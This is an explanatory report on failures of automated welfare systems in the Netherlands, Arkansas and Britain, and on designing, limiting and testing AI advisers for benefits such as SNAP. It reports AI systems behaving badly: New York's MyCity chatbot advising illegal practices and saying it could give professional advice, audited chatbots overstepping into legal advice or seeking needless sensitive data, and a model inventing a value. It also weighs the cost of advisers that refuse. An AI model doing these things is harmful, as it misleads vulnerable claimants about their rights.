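The repayment rule did the most damage. Suppose a parent's childcare cost €12,000, of which the benefit covered €10,000 and she owed the other €2,000. If she had proof of paying only €1,500 of her share, the tax authority treated the whole claim as invalid and demanded all €10,000 back, rather than the €500 or so one might expect. A missing signature on a contract could have the same effect.

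Parents had to prove they were entitled to the money, but the authority often did not tell them which document was missing. It also labelled many of them as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary payment plan.

The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing rule for years. In October 2019 it reversed itself and held that the law allowed the tax authority to reduce a benefit in proportion to the fault. Parliament had not changed the law in the meantime, so the tax authority and the court had been reading it more harshly than they needed to.

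### Arkansas: cuts that nobody could explain

Arkansas's Medicaid programme pays for carers who help disabled people at home with washing, dressing and eating. Until 2016 a nurse visited each person and used her judgment to set their weekly hours of care. The state then began using an algorithm to set the hours. A nurse still asked a long list of questions, but the software used about 60 of the answers to place the person in one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours.

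The state reasonably argued that a formula would give people with the same needs the same hours of care, while nurses could reach different decisions or favour someone they had known for years. Some people did receive more care under the new system.

Lecher's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018), in The Verge, describes the case of Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose care fell from 56 hours a week to 32 although her condition had not improved. When people asked about such cuts, the nurses could say only that the computer had set the hours, and they no longer had the power to change them.

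A lawsuit revealed the errors. Lecher reports that the company that installed the software had used a version that did not account for problems with diabetes. The code also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong hours, usually too few. A patient could not have found these systematic errors from a letter that gave only the new total. The lawyer Kevin De Liban recalled that nobody on the state's staff could explain the formula either.

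Some faults came from the design rather than the code. On a question about foot problems, an assessor recorded none for a person who had no foot. The answer was literally correct, but it led the formula to score the amputee as needing less help. A nurse using her own judgment would hardly have made that mistake.

The courts stopped the algorithm on procedural grounds. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court held that the department had probably not given the public proper notice of the change, because its announcement did not explain that a formula would replace the nurses' discretion. A lower court barred the state from using the algorithm in 2018. Neither ruling depended on whether the formula measured people's needs accurately.

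### Britain: travel records and Child Benefit

Child Benefit supports 6.9 million British families, who get £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further one. To qualify, a parent must normally live in the UK. But after HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, approves a claim for a newborn, it may have no further contact with the family until the child is 16. If the family moves abroad without reporting it, payments can continue for years. HMRC estimates that fraud and error cost £270 million in 2024–25, or 2% of spending on the benefit, and emigration is one of the most common causes.

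*HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, gives the fullest account of HMRC's attempt to find these families. HMRC wanted to use the Home Office's travel data, which comes mainly from passenger details that airlines supply before departure and so includes people who booked a flight but never boarded it. The Home Office warned HMRC that it could use the data to start an enquiry but not to establish where someone lived.

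#### A pilot with a safeguard

In the pilot, which ran from March to December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 claimants chosen at random. The Home Office found 4,262 who seemed to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more.

Experienced HMRC staff then looked for signs of a continuing job in Britain using Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and deduct tax. This check removed 527 people, and simpler checks, such as whether the claimant had died, removed another 79. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It ended the benefit of anyone who did not reply.

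HMRC judged 61% of those people ineligible, compared with about half in its other Child Benefit enquiries. It forecast savings of £366 million over five years and a return of £14 for every £1 spent. It also said the result supported suspending payments at the start of an enquiry, although 1,411 eligible families in the pilot had lost their payments while they proved where they lived.

#### What changed at rollout

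HMRC planned to use experienced compliance staff for the full scheme, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. Managers thought the PAYE check needed too much judgment for them. At a workshop in May 2025, the people running the scheme moved the check from the start of the process to the end, so that staff did it only after HMRC had stopped the payments. No senior official had to approve the change, and nobody formally assessed its risks.

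At the same workshop, they lengthened the form used for trips to most European countries from 14 questions to 73. HMRC believes most claimants received the new form, which it had not tested on them. The form asked for evidence including bank statements, tickets for the return journey, a school letter and a summary of medical records, and people had a month to reply.

HMRC did not plan the last change and noticed it only after the rollout had begun. The Home Office had searched for absences over the previous five years instead of the previous 12 months, so HMRC questioned some parents about a trip they had taken before their child was born.

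The scheme began in August 2025 with a few hundred enquiries a week. HMRC opened 5,240 in the week of 20 October, and it suspended 23,794 claims in all. *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, an investigation by the Northern Irish news site The Detail, reports that one of these claims belonged to a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. Other claimants had flown out of the country and come home by ferry or train, which the data did not cover.

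The clearest systematic error was in Northern Ireland. Many people there fly out of Belfast but return through Dublin and cross the border by road, so the data showed them leaving and never returning. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), wrote to Parliament that 744 of the 826 Northern Irish claimants in the rollout (90%) were eligible. The pilot had missed the problem, and one of Marks's colleagues told MPs that it had probably included only about 140 people from Northern Ireland, too few for the pattern to stand out.

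HMRC realised something was wrong in mid-October, when calls from claimants rose and journalists and MPs began asking questions. Its count of complaints had not risen, but that count covered all of Child Benefit. HMRC still opened about 9,800 more enquiries in the two weeks beginning 13 October. It stopped at the end of the month, apologised, and let people confirm by phone that they lived in the UK. It used a simplified PAYE check to restore 5,327 claims by mid-November. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

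#### Why the error rate moved

On 13 January 2026, Marks told MPs that 71% of the people in the rollout were eligible and just under 5% were not (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Two months later he put the ineligible share at 40%. Most of the figures in the table come from his September letter. The second row combines his January evidence with a parliamentary answer (Tomlinson, *Child Benefit*, 2026).

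| Position at | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open | Ineligible share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 | 19% |
| End of December, as first reported | 17,048 | 1,109 | 5,637 | 6% |
| End of December, corrected | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8% |
| End of January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 5,700 | 27% |
| End of February | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 41% |
| 27 July | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 39% |

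Part of the change was a correction. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of the March letter, reports that HMRC had counted people whom its early checks had screened out and whose payments it had never stopped. That probably explains most of the drop of about 4,200 in the number of eligible people for December. The corrected figures also show far more cases still open.

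The rest of the change came from closing those cases. Eligible people wanted their money back, so they had a strong reason to reply quickly, and their cases closed first. HMRC waited longer before deciding about people who did not reply. In January and February it closed about 9,500 cases and found the claimant ineligible in roughly nine in ten. The early figures therefore made the scheme look worse than the final ones did, and any count taken before HMRC closed the cases without replies would have had the same bias.

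#### How to count people who do not reply

Marks told MPs in January that the 5,600 or so people with open cases had not answered calls or letters, and that HMRC presumed they had left the country. The share of suspensions that were wrong depends heavily on how one counts them. Using the figures HMRC had at the time:

- If they are left out, 17,048 of 18,157 suspensions were wrong, or 94%.
- If they all count as ineligible, 17,048 of 23,794 were wrong, or 72%.
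- If they all count as eligible, 22,685 of 23,794 were wrong, or 95%.

The error rate can therefore differ by more than 20 percentage points depending on the method, even with the same evidence about where these people live. HMRC's final figure is calculated much like the second method, because people who do not reply lose the benefit under its rules, and its table counts them with people whose evidence showed that they had moved.

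A failure to reply is better evidence here than it was in Michigan. A family that has emigrated is less likely to see a letter sent to its old address and has little reason to contest the decision, while a family still in Britain would probably notice that a regular payment had stopped. But some eligible people will have failed to reply because they were ill, had moved house or gave up on a form with 73 questions. People who asked HMRC to reconsider sometimes won, and the number it counted as ineligible fell from 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July. The Detail reports that HMRC later overturned about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility.

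The 14,400 people HMRC cleared may also include some who were ineligible, because HMRC accepted some people's word over the phone and gave claimants the benefit of the doubt in its simplified PAYE check. The true share of ineligible claimants could therefore be somewhat above or below 39%.

#### What the missing check explains

The National Audit Office's press release *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* says that HMRC suspended payments to "over 8000" eligible claimants without warning. The full report counts 8,829 people whom HMRC confirmed as eligible by April 2026, and separately lists 5,327 whose payments HMRC reinstated through the restored PAYE check. HMRC had also suspended the second group's payments without warning, so the better total is 14,156, or 59% of the suspensions.

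If HMRC had first run even the simplified PAYE check, it would have spared 5,327 families. The other 8,829 would still have lost their payments, because PAYE does not cover people who are self-employed or have no job. HMRC could have protected them only by using better travel data or by asking for evidence before it stopped the payments.

The pilot's 61% and the rollout's 39% are not directly comparable, because only the rollout's figure includes the people whom the PAYE check had removed. The National Audit Office included them in both and found that 54% of matches in the pilot were ineligible, against 38% in the rollout. The rollout was less accurate on either measure, but the gap is smaller on the National Audit Office's figures.

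HMRC puts the gross savings from the rollout at £60 million, less than half the £128 million it had expected for the first year. The £60 million works out at about £6,300 for each claim HMRC ended, or roughly two and a half years of benefit for a family with two children, so it must include more than one year's payments. The estimate is also accurate only if the people who did not reply were ineligible. Even allowing for some who were eligible, the scheme found many incorrect claims, and the National Audit Office encouraged HMRC to keep trying new methods.

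HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026. It now checks PAYE records first, uses data on ferry and train travel, and gives people a month to reply before suspending their payments. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, finding the claimant ineligible in nearly half of those it closed. That share could rise as HMRC closes the cases where people have not replied. Marks now expects the scheme to save less over five years than HMRC originally forecast.

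### Was the software to blame?

Some people who have studied these scandals think the software mattered little. They argue that governments set out to save money, treated claimants as suspects and wrote or interpreted the law harshly, and that computers only carried out the policy. The best evidence for this view comes from the Netherlands, where officials demanded repayment, judges upheld the demands for years, and investigators stopped payments to whole groups of families without a model to select them. The Dutch parliament's later inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), blamed ministers, parliament and the courts.

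The British case is close to a natural experiment, because the pilot and the rollout used the same kind of data for the same purpose. Much of the difference between them came from a staffing problem, a longer form and a check in the wrong place. HMRC also told the National Audit Office that it did not automate its decisions, since staff opened the enquiries, suspended the payments and decided who was eligible. In Michigan, the agency chose to treat a failure to reply as fraud, and programmers coded that rule into the system.

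People who administer benefits manually also make many mistakes. Michigan's investigators took part in thousands of false findings. Before Arkansas adopted its algorithm, a person's hours of care could depend on which nurse visited. About half of HMRC's ordinary Child Benefit enquiries concern people who turn out to be eligible, although an enquiry is much less harmful than a wrong decision.

This explains well why the agencies treated people unfairly, but not why they treated so many people unfairly so quickly. Michigan's staff could hardly have written tens of thousands of fraud findings in under two years if they had needed to read each file. Under Robodebt, the Australian department sent as many letters in a week as the number of files its officers had once reviewed in a year. When an officer has to spend time on every case, an unlawful policy harms fewer people before someone stops it.

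Speed also made HMRC less likely to notice a mistake in time. It opened a few hundred enquiries a week for six weeks, then increased the number more than tenfold in about a month. Most of the families lost their payments before the calls became impossible to miss. Staff made each decision, but data matching had given them more than 40,000 names, and nothing in the process required them to look for reasons a name might be wrong.

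Automation also changed the pattern of errors. An official who misreads one family's file may read the next one correctly, but an automated system repeats the same error in every similar case. When the Arkansas code mishandled cerebral palsy, people with the condition could not hope for a better result from another visit. Similarly, every traveller who returned to Belfast through Dublin looked like an emigrant. These errors can be easier to repair once someone finds them, because one correction can fix them all, while scattered human errors have to be found one at a time. HMRC, for example, restored 5,327 payments in a few weeks with a single check.

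The software contributed to the scandals, but better software alone would not have prevented them. Automation determined how many families faced a false suspicion, and the harm to each family depended largely on law and policy. Likewise, the harm from an AI adviser's wrong answer depends on how many people receive it and largely on how law and policy treat those people.

### Causes by case

The table includes Robodebt for comparison. In all five cases the agency acted on a conclusion that its evidence did not support, and the people affected had to discover or disprove the error. Outsiders did much to expose these errors.

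| Case | Fault in the data or rule | Choice that made it harmful | What exposed or stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Annual income spread evenly over fortnights | Silence confirmed the debt, and officials did not apply adverse tribunal rulings to other cases | Federal Court cases |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Income spreading and false matches between records | Silence counted as fraud, with a fourfold penalty | Lawsuits, journalists and a state review |
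| Childcare benefit, Netherlands | Nationality used as a sign of risk, and suspicion of everyone who used certain agencies | Full repayment for small faults, with parents left to prove their entitlement | Parents and their lawyers, the Ombudsman, journalists and parliament |
| Home care, Arkansas | Wrong code for cerebral palsy and diabetes, and questions that missed obvious needs | Nurses could not change the result, and staff could not explain it | Lawsuits |
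| Child Benefit, UK | Booked flights treated as departures, and no record of many return journeys | HMRC stopped payments before asking questions and moved the PAYE check to the end | Claimants' calls, journalists and MPs |

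## Deciding what an AI adviser may answer

Michigan's false fraud findings left records, so the agency could later reopen the cases and refund the money. Wrong advice from an AI adviser may leave no case to reopen. If the adviser wrongly tells a woman that she earns too much for SNAP and she believes it, she never applies. The state makes no decision about her, so she gets no letter and has nothing to appeal. The adviser's owner may keep a log of the conversation, but the log won't show that she qualified or that she gave up.

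Even without software, people miss out on benefits because they wrongly believe they are ineligible. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* cites earlier research in which about half of the people eligible for SNAP thought they were not. That figure probably covers only eligible people who weren't claiming, since most eligible Americans do claim. An AI adviser could correct many of these beliefs, but it could also confirm them.

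Advice is less dangerous than a decision in one respect. A decision system stops a payment whether or not the claimant agrees, while someone who doubts an adviser can ask a charity, or apply and see. This protects people only if they check. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* reports interviews with ten SNAP applicants whom the programme had turned down at least once. They read a sample rejection letter and then tried a prototype assistant. The researchers warned them that its answers could be wrong, but five accepted the answers without wanting to check them. Some of the others would have looked for an official website or phoned the SNAP office. This suggests that a warning alone does not make people check, though the sample was small and unusual, since nine of the ten had a degree.

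A wrong "no" also does more harm than a wrong "yes". If the adviser wrongly tells the woman that she qualifies, she wastes time on an application that the agency rejects. If it wrongly tells her that she doesn't, she could lose $200 a month, or $2,400 over a year. If she values the time an application takes at $60, applying is worthwhile when her chance of success is above 60 ÷ 2,400, or 2.5%. An adviser should therefore hardly ever tell someone not to apply, though it can explain what might count against them. Immigration status is an important exception, because an application gives the government information about the household.

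### Sorting questions by the cost of a mistake

Four tests help to decide how an adviser should treat a question:

- How much could the person lose?
- Could they get it back?
- How near is a deadline?
- How far does the answer depend on facts about them?

| Question | Possible loss | Can it be undone? | Deadline | Personal facts | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When is the office open? | A wasted trip | Yes | Seldom matters | None | Answer from the official page |
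| Should I apply? | Months of benefit | Usually only for the future | Each month of delay costs money | Many | Ask questions, estimate the result, and encourage an application if in doubt |
| Must I report a cut in my working hours? | Benefit, a debt or a penalty | Partly | Days or weeks, depending on the household | Several | Ask questions, give the rule, and suggest reporting if in doubt |
| How do I answer a fraud letter? | Benefit, a large debt or prosecution | Often not | The date in the letter | Nearly all, some of them disputed | Explain the letter and the deadline, then hand over to a person |

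How an AI adviser should answer a question depends mostly on how much the answer turns on personal facts. It can get an office's opening hours from an official page, but to say whether a particular mother should apply, it needs to know her circumstances. How sure the adviser has to be depends on how much she could lose from a wrong answer, how likely it is that the loss could be undone, and how soon the deadline is. The adviser should go by the most serious of these factors rather than their average. For example, a wrong answer about opening hours is serious if the office closes at noon and her papers are due that day.

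A cut in working hours has different consequences for different people, and an adviser told only "my hours were cut" cannot tell which apply. A café worker with a young child loses income and probably qualifies for a larger benefit, so reporting the cut helps her. But SNAP requires many adults without young children to work at least 80 hours a month, and a cut from 90 hours to 70 could end their benefit. Some households must report such a change soon after it happens, while others can wait for a periodic report. Someone who fails to report a change when the rules require it can lose the benefit or even face a fraud charge.

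A fraud letter does badly on all four tests, as Michigan's questionnaires showed. An AI adviser can still immediately explain the allegation, give the reply deadline, list documents worth finding and describe how to request the agency's evidence. But someone with legal training should advise on what to admit or deny. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes a similar limit for appeals, that AI should explain deadlines and requirements but not recommend whether or how to appeal.

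US law draws the line differently. In general, people who are not lawyers may give legal information but may not apply the law to someone's specific situation, as Escher, Elliott and colleagues explain in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026). That rule depends only on whether the answer relies on personal facts. Taken literally, it treats telling a mother that she probably qualifies for SNAP the same as telling a suspect what to admit, although the possible harm is very different.

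### Answering from official text

The most cautious way to answer is to stay close to official guidance, as GOV.UK Chat does. Nava's *Building a trustworthy AI chatbot* describes a stricter version for caseworkers at organisations that help families find and claim benefits. The chatbot uses only the official documents those caseworkers train on, and it is instructed to say when the documents don't contain an answer. The model identifies the paragraphs it used, and ordinary software copies the quotations from them. This prevents the model from inventing a quotation, but the quotation can still come from the wrong rule.

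Claimants and agencies use different words, which makes it harder to find the right rule. Sapru (2026), in *The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap*, wrote 25 questions about US benefits, each once in official language and once in everyday language. A standard keyword search of 51 rules put the right one in its top five results for all 25 official versions but only 11 of the everyday ones. Someone who writes "my heat is about to get shut off" uses almost none of the words in a rule about the Low Income Home Energy Assistance Program.

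Adding a short list of equivalents, such as "food stamps" for SNAP, raised the result from 11 to 20. Sapru wrote both the list and the questions, so the list would probably help real users less. Many assistants search by meaning instead of matching words, which should narrow the gap, but the study did not test that method. If the search misses the right rule, the user may get an answer based on a neighbouring rule and see no sign of the mistake.

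A model can leave out something important even when it has the right document. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* reports four experiments that researchers at Georgetown University ran in 2024 and early 2025. In one, they gave several states' manuals to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, and asked 19 questions about each. For SNAP, the states' average scores ranged from 4.2 to 4.8 out of 5 for accuracy, but only from 1.7 to 3.2 for completeness.

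When the researchers asked who was eligible for SNAP in Georgia, the model began its list with an age range of 53 to 59, apparently taken from the rules on work requirements. A 30-year-old who read that answer might not apply for benefits. Current models are much better, but they can still use only the passages that the search program finds.

### Asking for missing facts

An adviser can instead ask about the person's circumstances before it answers. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (Toles, Balwani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 82 New York City programmes and simulated households of up to six people. The models, now old, often stopped asking before they had all the relevant facts. They asked only about the user when another member of the household might have qualified, and they asked for a child's age without checking that there was a child.

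The researchers then had a model turn the rules into a program before the conversation began. The program ran until it needed a missing fact, which the assistant asked the user for. This gave better results than letting the model plan the conversation, but the program could not continue if the user replied "I don't know". Real claimants will often give that answer, for example when asked whether a relative lists them as a dependant for tax.

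Newer models also fail to ask for important facts. Escher and colleagues tested 23 models from 2023 to 2026 on situations from 65 court cases in fields such as immigration and bankruptcy, though not benefits. Four lawyers reviewed a sample of the conversations and found that the chatbots sometimes missed essential facts and sometimes asked for sensitive information they did not need. Some of the immigration advice could have made people more visible to officials trying to deport them. An adviser should therefore ask only for facts that could change its answer, and explain why it needs them.

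### Using formulas that people wrote

PeerCoPilot, an assistant for staff at a New Jersey mental health organisation, leaves the eligibility rules to conventional software. As Mo, Raman and colleagues describe in *PeerCoPilot* (2025), it works in three steps:

1. A staff member types in a description of someone's situation, and GPT-4 extracts facts such as age, monthly income and savings.
2. Formulas that the developers translated by hand from government websites estimate whether the person is likely to qualify for each benefit.
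3. GPT-4 includes the results in its reply.

All nine staff members in an on-site study were willing to use the tool. The evaluation focused on usability and on the local services the tool recommended, so it gives little evidence of how often the eligibility estimates were right. It does show that gaps in the hand-built part can weaken the advice. The tool recommended services from a vetted database with few entries on housing, and experts rated its housing suggestions 3.7 out of 5, against 4.4 for an ordinary language model.

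An AI adviser can also apply a correct formula to the wrong facts. The claimant with a net income of $1,000 a month and a maximum allotment of $500 should get $200. If she doesn't say how often she receives the $1,000 and the model records it as two-weekly income, the formula uses about $2,167 a month. Thirty per cent of that is $650, more than the maximum, so the adviser tells her she would get nothing. The adviser should repeat the facts to her ("$1,000 every two weeks, is that right?") before it gives a result.

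A mistake in the formula is a systematic error, as in Arkansas, but a benefits specialist can read the formula, test it on cases with known answers and correct it once for everybody. Exceptions make this harder because even ten yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,024 ways. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how language models apply rules with exceptions, notes that large sets of hand-built rules need manual audits to stay consistent.

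#### Can a model write the formulas?

The remaining Georgetown experiments tested whether a model could do more of this work. The researchers first gave GPT-4o a template with blanks for values such as income limits. Without reference text, it got none of the income or asset limits right for Georgia, Pennsylvania or Texas. With passages from the state manuals, it filled in almost everything correctly. One exception was how long Georgia approves a claim for. The relevant passage was missing from the database, and the model gave a wrong value instead of leaving a blank.

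They then asked GPT-4o for a program to decide who in Georgia must register for work as a condition of SNAP, and tried three approaches:

- Short instructions produced a program that checked a person's school status without ever asking for it, and so crashed.
- Detailed instructions worked best, but the results were only partly correct.
- Working in stages, from a summary to an outline to code, made matters worse because each stage inherited the mistakes of the one before. The summary omitted exemptions for people aged 51 to 59 who were medically unfit or caring for a child under six. The outline exempted all carers without checking whom they cared for. The final program did not run.

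Current models write far better code, so these results are weak evidence of how often a model would fail today, but the kinds of mistake are still worth knowing. A developer would notice a crash but could miss the omission of the medical exemption, because the program would still run while giving wrong answers to people who were ill. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that language models translate the law into code, formal software verify it and people adjudicate. For benefits, those people should include someone who knows the exceptions.

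### Handing over, declining and the cost of caution

Handing a difficult question to a person helps only if a person is available. The applicants in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* described waiting hours in phone queues and days or weeks for email replies. Some put off or abandoned applications. An adviser that gives out the number of a busy phone line has in effect declined to answer. In a proper handover, the adviser passes on the question, the relevant facts and the deadline, with the claimant's permission, and tells the claimant what to do if nobody replies in time.

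People give inconsistent answers too. One applicant pointed out that a caseworker might count money from a relative as a loan or as income. Another liked asking software for help because "you can ask questions all day long and it's not gonna care."

Refusing to answer is the safest choice for the adviser's owner, but often not for the claimant. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found that low-income Americans get too little legal help or none with 92% of their civil legal problems, according to Sapru. If an official adviser refuses a question, many people will guess or ask a general chatbot.

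Suppose 100 eligible people are unsure whether to apply for a benefit, and 50 of them would not apply without advice. An AI adviser wrongly tells 10 of the 100 that they don't qualify, and everyone follows its advice. Ten people then miss out instead of 50. But if the mistakes fall evenly, about five of those ten would have applied without the adviser, so it has harmed them. Refusing to answer would have avoided those five losses, but about 45 people who got the benefit because of the adviser would have missed out.

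Escher and colleagues cite evidence that lawyers complain about unlicensed legal advice more often than consumers do, and that most enforcement officials see few serious injuries to consumers in a year. This gives some support to people who think the limits are too strict, but it is weak evidence about benefits because someone who never applied doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

### What AI developers require

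The companies that supply the models also restrict how customers use them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas, requires a qualified person with authority to change a "high-risk" recommendation to review it before it reaches anyone who might rely on it. The recipient must also be told that AI helped produce it. High-risk uses include advising people on their legal rights, preparing legal documents for them to sign or file, and determining whether they are eligible for a public benefit.

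The policy does not require review when the model gives general information, explains a decision that a qualified person has already made, or applies a fixed formula without exercising judgment about the individual. An agency can also grant or continue a benefit without review if the result is wholly favourable to the claimant. That exception still carries risk, because a payment made in error can become an overpayment.

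Nobody can review each answer from a public adviser that replies in seconds, so such an adviser must stay within the exemptions or have separate terms, which Anthropic may arrange with some governments. Explaining Pension Credit is clearly exempt, but telling a particular pensioner that she would get it may not be. A formula like PeerCoPilot's would probably be exempt if it used plain facts such as age, but it might not be if the model had to decide whether money from a relative was a loan or income.

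OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit tools that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. This rule matters more in the United States than in Britain, where benefits advisers need no licence. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits automated decisions made without human supervision that seriously harm people's rights, for example in social welfare, but this rule does not cover advice itself.

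These policies are terms of use. A company can suspend a customer who breaks them, but they don't give claimants a right to correct advice. An organisation also can't rely on the model to refuse questions that its service should not answer. Escher and colleagues classified 58.4% of all responses in their audit as legal advice of the kind that courts reserve for lawyers. Claude Fable 5, from 2026, gave far more such advice than Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2025. Between the two releases, Anthropic dropped a principle that its models should avoid seeming to give specific legal advice and should suggest a lawyer instead.

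### Stricter limits on acting for a claimant

OpenAI also prohibits automating high-stakes "submissions" in areas such as law and essential government services without human review. Submitting a form warrants stricter rules than answering a question because a person who reads advice can notice a mistake before acting on it, but loses that chance if the software sends the form itself. The agency may also later use a false entry as evidence of fraud. Under Robodebt, clicking "Next" on a web page was enough to admit a debt.

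An adviser can safely download a form, save a draft or set a reminder, because the claimant can easily undo these actions. Before it submits anything, it should show the claimant each entry and its source, leave unknown answers blank, and get the claimant's approval. It should never admit an overpayment, agree to a repayment, withdraw an appeal or answer a fraud allegation without specific permission. A general permission to "deal with my benefits" is not enough, because the claimant may not have realised what they were agreeing to.

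Waiting for approval can harm a claimant if a deadline passes, so the adviser should ask first for whatever protects the claimant's position. A SNAP application needs only a name, an address and a signature to establish the filing date, from which the agency normally calculates the first payment. A claimant who is short of time can submit those right away and complete the rest of the form later.

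## Testing the advice before launch

An AI adviser can stay within its limits and still give wrong answers. Its owner needs to know how often that happens before claimants rely on it. New York City launched a chatbot with little evidence of how often its answers would be wrong.

New York City introduced the MyCity chatbot in September 2023 to explain local rules to business owners. When reporters asked it ordinary questions in March 2024, it replied that employers could take workers' tips, shops could refuse cash and landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*. All three practices are generally illegal in New York. The city extended the chatbot to general city services in 2025.

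The mayor, Eric Adams, kept the chatbot running and argued that it needed real-world use to improve. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, told Fortune (2024) that the city was releasing "unproven" software without oversight. Officials added a warning not to treat the responses as professional advice, but the chatbot answered yes when the reporters asked whether they could use it for professional business advice.

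The city says it tested the chatbot. But at a council hearing later that year, a city technology official could not give details of the pre-launch testing, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy* (2024). The city's auditor received only a one-page summary of the 2023 test, which was too brief to show whether the test had covered wrong or inconsistent responses. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* (2025) describes tests the auditors then ran themselves. They asked how a business should dispose of its rubbish and got a refusal, then asked again in the same words and got a detailed answer. A question about summer camps failed when it contained the words "kid 5 year old" but worked with "5 year old kid".

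The city told the auditors that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate, but it had calculated that figure without some of the questions people asked. With all the questions included, the auditors put accuracy in August 2025 between 84.8% and 92.7%.

A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable", and the city had taken it down by 4 February 2026, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*. Reporters found its faults by asking a handful of simple questions, so even a modest test before launch should have revealed them.

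### Building the test

A sound test has five steps:

1. Collect questions that claimants really ask, in their own words.
2. Have benefits specialists write down the points that a good answer to each question must contain.
3. Mark serious errors separately from the overall score.
4. Test whole conversations as well as single answers.
5. Have real people use the adviser, and check what they decide to do.

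Testers can draw good questions from call-centre records and charity caseworkers' notes. They should leave the questions as written, with their spelling mistakes, missing facts and wrong assumptions, since the adviser will have to handle such questions. They should also ask each question several times and in several wordings, because of the inconsistency the New York auditors found.

The owner should also keep some test questions hidden from the developers. Otherwise they may correct the answers to the test questions, which would raise the score without helping people who ask something else. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), a technical account by the Government Digital Service, says the team avoids fixes aimed at particular queries because the tool covers hundreds of thousands of pages.

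For the second step, suppose the café worker with a young child asks whether she must report a cut in her hours. A specialist might require four points:

- Her benefit will probably rise.
- Her household must report the change by a certain date, or can wait for its next periodic report.
- The 80-hour work rule probably doesn't apply to her.
- She can report the change online or by phone.

An answer with three of these points scores 75%, whether it leaves out the phone number or the deadline. But leaving out the deadline is a *serious error*, meaning wrong or incomplete advice that could cause someone who follows it to lose a payment, miss a deadline, or incur a debt or penalty. The specialist should therefore also list the omissions and false statements that would make an answer dangerous, such as telling a claimant that she earns too much to apply when she doesn't.

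Health researchers already report such errors separately. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 gave acceptable advice on how urgently to seek care in 88.7% of 150 responses, but it made a major safety error in four of the 50 high-risk cases, or 8%. The overall figure alone does not show how often the model put a seriously ill person at risk.

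### Public Benefits Bench

The most detailed public test of advice about SNAP is Vals AI's Public Benefits Bench. Its 459 scenarios cover every US state and two territories. Each has an opening question, such as whether a one-time work bonus affects eligibility in Indiana, and background facts, such as the size of the bonus, that emerge only in conversation. SNAP specialists validated the 2,931 required points used to grade responses. Vals AI randomly chose 230 of the scenarios to use only for published scores. A model's published score is the share of the required points in those scenarios that its responses meet.

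In the test, one AI model gives the advice, a second plays the claimant, and a third judges the responses against the specialists' points. In a study first published in June 2026, Vals AI tested 12 models under four conditions. The last column gives the average scores of the same 12 models on the first version of the test, which used the same 459 scenarios. Those scores come from the Vals AI archive page.

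| Condition | Average score, current version | Average score, first version |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, single answer | 28.2% | 41.1% |
| With web search | 32.7% | 48.0% |
| With conversation | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| With both | 58.4% | 55.0% |

In the current version, conversation adds 24.5 percentage points and web search only 4.5. Vals AI concludes that developers should prioritize conversation, because a model that can ask questions learns the facts it needs. The first version supports this much more weakly, since conversation added 7.6 points and search 6.9. Neither account explains the difference. Both features probably help, but it isn't safe to conclude that conversation helps five times as much as search.

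The gain from conversation may also be smaller with real claimants. In one example published by Vals AI, someone in Missouri asks how long unused benefits stay on a payment card. The notes for the model playing the claimant included points that the specialists wanted in the answer. A simulated claimant with such notes can ask about things a real one would not know to raise.

The same example shows that a response can score low and still give safe advice. The tested model could not confirm which of two federal options Missouri uses, so it told the claimant to assume the stricter one, under which each deposit expires 274 days after the state issues it. According to the specialists' notes, this is Missouri's rule. The response met three of five required points and scored 60%, but anyone who followed it would have spent the money before it expired.

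#### What the best score means

Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score in the June study, 68.1%. By 12 October, Claude Opus 5 led with 76.93%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.90%. Vals AI still considers these scores far too low for models to answer SNAP questions unsupervised.

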